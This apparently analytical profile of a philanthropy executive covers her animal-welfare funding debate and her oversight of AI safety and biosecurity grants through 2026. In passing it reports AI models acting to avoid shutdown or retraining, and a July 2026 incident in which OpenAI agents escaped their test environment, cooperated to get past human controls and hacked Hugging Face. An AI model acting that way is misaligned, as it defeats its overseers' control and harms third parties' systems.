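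Another commenter asked why uncertainty should favour the existing split. A funder that followed its best estimate would not spend several times as much on people if animals looked even slightly better. Worldview diversification answers this, but it fits poorly with her journal article, published a few months later. There she recommends moving money to wherever the next dollar does the most good, though a footnote excludes farm animals from that method. She also writes that animal grants may relieve "much more suffering than other opportunities", even if animals feel only a small fraction of what humans do.

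Her doubts about Rethink's figures have better support. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, pointed out that the result depends on which species' value is fixed at 1. If a chicken's welfare is equally likely to matter as much as a human's or a thousandth as much, fixing the human's value at 1 gives the chicken an average of about 0.5, but fixing the chicken's at 1 gives the human an average of about 500, which makes the chicken seem only about 1/500 as important. Shulman thought that fixing the human's value had largely determined Rethink's conclusion. Rethink's team replied that this was a real concern, but that simpler animals might also feel pain more intensely than their brain size suggests.

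Shulman still favoured animal welfare over GHW's other grants at the margin, because so few donors support it. The critic emphasised this a year later in *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, noting that most of the critical commenters agreed that the next dollar should go to animal welfare. This claim is weaker than the original demand for a majority of the budget, but Oehlsen's reply answers it less than any other part of the criticism.

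## President: overseeing work on AI and biosecurity

Oehlsen added AI to her duties in March 2025, the same month that Berger admitted Open Philanthropy had been spending too little on AI safety research. Its AI safety grants are expected to grow about sixfold, from $168 million in 2024 to more than $1 billion in 2026. Nearly all of its AI money goes towards preventing catastrophes, although she and Berger expect AI to turn out well. They defended this focus on catastrophes in two essays in 2025.

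### The programme she took over

In 2024, Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems reliable and controllable. Berger wrote in his March 2025 review that this was "too slow". The organisation had struggled to hire qualified senior staff and had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. Berger thought it had also been slow to notice that better AI was making this research more useful. Researchers could now study long-predicted dangers in real models, some of which had acted strategically to avoid being turned off or retrained.

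Efforts to catch up started before Oehlsen took charge. Peter Favaloro took over the technical grants in late 2024, and researchers could already apply for at least $40 million through Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). She inherited the head of the team and its research priorities. Berger planned to spend the $40 million over the following few months, so most of the awards were probably made after she took charge.

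The call helped raise spending on technical safety to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to Berger's Coefficient Giving letter of March 2026. Some of the credit for that first increase belongs to the people who planned it before Oehlsen arrived. The larger increase in 2026 is more clearly her achievement, though it also needed a willing donor, and Berger described Good Ventures as eager to give faster.

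In her September 2026 Coefficient Giving post, Oehlsen gave broader totals that include security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting people who enter the field).

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety alone | $46m | $157m | not given |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m by September |

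Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity work, which Oehlsen has overseen since mid-2024. His plan against engineered pandemics relies on protective equipment such as respirators, buildings that resist the spread of disease, systems that detect unfamiliar pathogens, and fast development of medical treatments. His team also supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. In December 2024, the fund and a group of scientists warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Oehlsen had overseen the programme for only about half a year by then, so she probably contributed little to the project.

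### Why fund both progress and safety

In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen explain why one funder pays both to speed up science and to guard against its dangers. They signed the piece jointly, so it doesn't show where her views differ from his.

They start by explaining why companies do too little research. A new idea, such as treating infections with penicillin, can help everyone, but its inventor captures only a small part of the value. They cite an estimate by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar of research spending returns about $14 to society.

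Preventing a catastrophe has the same problem, because people benefit whether or not they pay for it. AI companies also race each other to release products, and governments have been slow to respond. But making AI more capable already attracts enormous commercial investment, so a philanthropist's extra dollar makes little difference there, while it could do a lot for safety.

Berger and Oehlsen call the median outcome of AI "likely (very) positive" but still put most of the AI budget into addressing worst cases, since the median doesn't reflect how bad the rare outcomes would be. They also fund some neglected benefits of AI, such as David Baker's work on designing vaccines.

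They also argue that safety is itself a form of progress, an idea they take from the writer Jason Crawford. A safer technology is a better one, just as a faster or cheaper one is. Safety can also help a technology spread. Self-driving cars have advanced largely by becoming safer, while the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned many Americans against nuclear power. (They write that no new plants came online for 30 years afterwards, which goes too far, since American reactors already under construction kept opening until 1996.)

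This doesn't explain where the money goes, though it may reassure people who like technology. If safety makes a product better, companies have a reason to pay for it themselves, as the makers of self-driving cars do. The case for philanthropy is strongest for dangers that would mainly harm people other than the company and its customers.

Berger and Oehlsen concede that safety measures can do harm. Ethics boards often delay low-risk research by months, and environmental reviews meant to curb pollution now hold up clean energy projects. They also concede that nobody can know in advance what dangers a discovery will bring. Their colleague Matt Clancy weighed the benefits of science against forecasts of those dangers and found the benefits far larger when he excluded the most extreme disasters. Berger and Oehlsen see no principled reason to exclude them, and their biosecurity team thinks the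 forecasts he used were much too low.

Open Philanthropy funds metascience, the study of how to fund and conduct research better, partly because it could speed up useful biology. But faster biology could also make it easier to engineer a pandemic. As a compromise, the organisation decided to devote about 20% of its metascience portfolio to work that favours biosecurity. Berger and Oehlsen believe this is enough for the portfolio to reduce biological risk on balance.

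They don't show how they arrived at 20%. A higher estimate of the danger wouldn't necessarily call for a larger share, because it would raise both the harm from the other 80% and the benefit of the 20%. The right share depends on how much risk a dollar adds in one part and removes in the other, and they give no figure for either. They also don't describe a similar offset for AI. One grant they list supports research and advocacy on skilled immigration, to give the United States and other democracies the best AI talent. That could speed up the race between companies that they worry about elsewhere in the essay.

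### Visibility, safeguards and capacity

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen sort the AI grants by purpose. "Visibility" means learning what AI systems can do and where the technology is heading. "Safeguards" are technical and policy measures against the worst outcomes, and "capacity" means the people and institutions needed for this work.

The clearest examples come from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the third essay in the series, which Berger wrote with Liz Givens:

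- **Visibility:** Cybench, which Percy Liang of Stanford created with Open Philanthropy's support, tests how dangerous a model's hacking skills are before release.
- **Safeguards:** Redwood Research develops "AI control", safety methods meant to work even if a model actively tries to defeat them.
- **Capacity:** MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. It began with a $250,000 grant in 2019 and five fellows, and now takes around 100 people at a time.

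All of this work began before Oehlsen oversaw AI.

She and Berger want regulation to match the size of the risk. They cite California's SB 53, which required large developers to adopt certain safety practices, as an example of valuable work. They are usually sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. They also want democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries.

They say they fund people who disagree with them and each other, citing Open Philanthropy's support for the groups behind two apparently conflicting studies. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from the research organisation RAND, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack.

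### Too much caution, or too little

Some people in the AI industry think fears about safety are overstated. The journalist Ben Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organisation's links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good, helped make it a target for these critics. Berger thinks safety advocates may be partly to blame. In his March 2025 review, he wondered whether they had overstepped, and noted that the original version of a failed California bill seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful opponents.

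Berger and Oehlsen fund vaccines, scientific research and campaigns to loosen limits on building homes, which is a good answer to the charge that they oppose technology. Their case is weaker against someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is too unlikely to plan for, because limiting regulation to the worst cases still assumes that those cases are realistic. An incident in July 2026 strengthened their position. AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked the developer platform Hugging Face over several days. This was not a catastrophe, but the agents had worked together to get past human controls, which is the type of failure Berger and Oehlsen had warned about.

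On 15 October 2025, soon after the essays, the organisation renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), the focus on risks had led some people to think, wrongly, that the funder opposed AI development. The new name also leaves room for more grants that pursue AI's benefits. The funding areas and the way of choosing grants stayed the same.

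Other critics think the danger calls for much stronger action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, believes that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Someone who agrees with him would want to stop companies from building it and see little use in better tests and fellowships. Berger and Oehlsen don't argue against this view in either essay. They treat loss of control as one of several serious risks and see disagreement among experts as a reason to try different approaches.

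Berger and Oehlsen want AI safety to remain bipartisan, but Berger and Givens acknowledge that some conservative groups may not suit Good Ventures, their main donor. Partly for this reason, Coefficient Giving estimates that it can offer other donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the next AI grant Good Ventures would make. The estimate comes from an appeal for donors, so it deserves some caution, but if it is right, Good Ventures is leaving some of the best projects for others to fund.

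Berger and Givens also admit that the field's funding is concentrated in their organisation and Good Ventures, which makes their blind spots damaging. They cite their slow start on technical research as an example, and were glad that a smaller, independent fund was supporting such work in the meantime.

### Faster and larger grants in 2026

In March 2026, Berger warned that AI grants might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would spend time helping to start organisations that could use more money later. Six months later, Oehlsen reported that AI safety commitments were on course to nearly triple. Commitments in August alone came to $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

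Her main reason was that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. In her Coefficient Giving post, she wrote that she had come to expect it sooner because of rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of AI companies and her daily use of AI. She remained uncertain, and thought most of the work was worth doing even if the technology took much longer. She also expected new donors to enter the field, and wanted organisations to start growing now so they could use the money well.

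Her team shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The team approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Most of the Global Catastrophic Risks teams' grants over $20 million date from 2026. The largest in AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three. As in her earlier job, Oehlsen did not pick all these grants herself, and she names the grantmakers who recommended the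 money for Redwood and Epoch.

Moving this fast makes mistakes more expensive. MATS started with $250,000 and earned larger grants as it grew, whereas Resolution gets $160 million before it has a record. That may be the right choice if time is short. Oehlsen also expects to keep turning down many good proposals. But the organisation was disappointed with its earlier technical grants, and it is too soon to tell whether the new ones will do better. It also lost some of its most experienced thinkers on AI strategy in 2025, when Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson left. Berger wrote that he needed more researchers who could turn such thinking into plans for grants.

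Oehlsen thinks her teams are limited mainly by staff time, not money. There are also more promising projects than people available to run them, so she launched Project Tailwind, a search for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. She suggested that many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by founding one. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*, signed by "Emily, Jake, Ryan" and their team, compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators. The project was still open in November 2026 and offers a bounty for referring successful founders.

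### Money from the companies under scrutiny

Much of the new money Oehlsen is preparing for would come from people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that her grantees examine. For example, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate the Hugging Face hack eight months after Redwood received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies, so a crash in their value would cut funding for that scrutiny just as the need for it grew.

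For now, most of the money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, and Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz's wealth also depends heavily on AI. One commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might do less harm than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI progress had stalled.

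A crash could still leave the grantees in trouble. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, and if the new donors never arrive, it will probably need Coefficient to renew its grant on the same scale. Oehlsen acknowledges that nobody knows how much new money will come, or when.

### What the billions count

Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, its highest total so far and more than 50% above the year before. The AI safety and biosecurity commitments that Oehlsen reported for the year totaled $416 million, about two-fifths of that amount. The "over $1 billion" expected in 2026 is for AI safety alone. The donation announced in GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) is for global health, which is outside her portfolio.

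Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and TNW counts the GiveWell donation as roughly half of that. Oehlsen's AI grants would then use up the other half, leaving nothing for biosecurity or farm animals. She is probably counting commitments, some of which the organisation will pay over several years. The $2 billion estimate may also have been too low, since it dates from around the end of August, when AI commitments were rising fast.

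According to her Coefficient Giving staff page, Oehlsen has "managed teams allocating over $2 billion" since she joined. This total covers all the causes she has worked on, including the $900 million from her time at Global Health and Wellbeing. The figure was already on the page in April 2026, so it leaves out most of that year's surge.

Coefficient has not published a breakdown, and the known figures add up to less than $2 billion. Her AI and biosecurity totals for 2024 and 2025 would add at most about $450 million to the $900 million. The remaining $650 million or more probably includes grants from early 2026 and programmes missing from those totals, such as AI policy and global health research.

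Berger has overseen more than $3 billion of giving as co-chief executive and then sole chief executive, according to Coefficient Giving's *Alexander Berger*. Many of those grants also count towards Oehlsen's total, because he was in charge of the work she managed.
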